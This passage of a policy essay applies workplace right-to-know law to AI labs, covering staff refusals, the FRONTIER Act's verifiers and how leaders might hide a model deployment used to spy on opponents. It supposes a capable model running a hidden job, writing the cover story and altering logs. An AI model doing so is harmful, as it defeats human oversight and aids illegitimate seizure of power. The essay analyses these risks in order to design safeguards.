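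The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962), seven machinists walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not fire them for it. An engineer at an AI lab who stops work alone for her own reasons has no such protection. If ten colleagues joined her, they could argue that knowing what they are working on is a working condition.

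Staff would have a weaker claim to protection if they said they were acting for the people whose messages Heron reads. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB refused to protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline, because their concern was for the residents. Staff who object to a model's use for ethical reasons are in much the same position.

Striking would also cause problems. Employees who strike lose their pay, and the employer can usually hire permanent replacements. Staff who refuse only the work on Heron risk losing protection altogether, because the NLRB generally does not protect partial strikes. New Jersey's rule lets a worker refuse to work with one substance and still be paid. That suits an AI lab far better, since most objectors would be willing to do the rest of their work.

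One engineer's refusal would rarely delay a lab, so a law could also bar the lab from starting a new use, or changing an existing one, while its answer to a valid request about that use is overdue. The lab could end the delay by answering or by sending its secrecy claim to a reviewer. Uses already under way should continue, so that a hospital that relies on a model doesn't lose it because the lab missed a deadline.

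### If leaders leave a use off the list

The hardest objection to a right to know at AI labs is that chemical law works on employers who mostly comply. A careless body shop will fix its data sheets after a fine, but an executive who plans to use a model to spy on political opponents will not write a sheet about it, and will ignore a request from an employee who hears of the plan. On this view, a right to know burdens honest labs and does not stop the people who most need to be stopped.

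Chemical regulators have dealt with employers who hid a danger. In February 1983, Stefan Golab died of cyanide poisoning at Film Recovery Systems, a company near Chicago that extracted silver from used X-ray film. Prosecutors charged that the company had not told him he was working with cyanide. A judge convicted three company officials of murder in 1985, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 1990 and ordered a new trial. By later accounts, an OSHA inspector had visited a few months before Golab's death, found a normal injury rate in the company's log, and left without looking at the work area.

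An inspector of an AI lab who read only the model use sheets could make the same mistake. The inspector would need to check the list of deployments against records that people keep for other reasons, such as contracts, bills, access logs and the schedule of which chips are running what. The misleading label at 3M came to light because it did not match the warning the supplier had written.

The FRONTIER Act would create inspectors with something like the necessary access. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. Its work would cover internal use. It would report at least every six months and describe any important limits on its access. A lab that denied access could pay up to $1 million per day of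 violation.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend internal use of a model, including by particular people. Anyone who wilfully defied the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Those powers are strong, but the bill targets other dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's own crimes only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight". An executive who personally directs a model to watch political opponents is providing that oversight, so a verifier might have no reason to look. The lab would also choose and pay its verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to investigate.

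Even a determined inspector might miss a small project. Suppose a lab has 500,000 chips and its records show what 99.5% of them are doing. The other 2,500 would fill more than 300 eight-chip servers and could run many copies of a model. Inspectors would need unusually exact records to find a use of that size, and whoever was hiding it might control the records.

Penalties for false records are another answer to the objection that leaders could hide a use. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a person who knowingly makes a false statement in a required record can go to prison for six months and pay a fine of $10,000. Neither that penalty nor a much longer sentence would deter someone trying to seize power, since they expect either to escape prosecution or to face worse charges. But penalties could deter the people around them, who have more to lose. If the heads of infrastructure,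 security and finance each had to certify every month that the list was complete, a leader who wanted to hide a use would have to deceive all three or persuade them to commit a crime.

A leader who wanted to hide a use would probably find it easier to file a bland sheet than to file none. The sheet might describe the model as a "research assistant for the executive team", which might be true but incomplete. Under the rule suggested earlier, this model would need a full sheet because only a handful of people can use it. A reviewer could then compare a random sample of the model's logs with its stated purpose. The sample would have to be large, because a few improper requests among thousands of innocent ones are easy to miss.

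Ordinary staff may be the best safeguard against a hidden use, because they can notice what is missing. Today, an engineer who sees an unfamiliar job running on the company's chips will assume that it belongs to another team. If every deployment had to have a number, a job without one would be suspicious, like an unlabelled drum. She could report it without knowing its purpose or proving that it was dangerous. The lab could also build its systems to reject any job without a number. A leader could order someone to bypass the check, but that person would then know about the hidden job.

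This safeguard is weaker when the hidden use involves fewer people. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% with 20 people and 14% with three. The 5% is invented, but the example illustrates the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders with a capable model may need fewer people to help them. The model could run the job, write the cover story and alter the logs.

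A lab could slow leaders' attempts to hide a use by requiring two people from different teams, not models, to approve any change to the logs or to the check on deployment numbers. The rule would have to be in place before leaders had anything to hide. Once a few people control the chips, the records and a model that can do their staff's work, nobody else would be able to notice that the list was incomplete.
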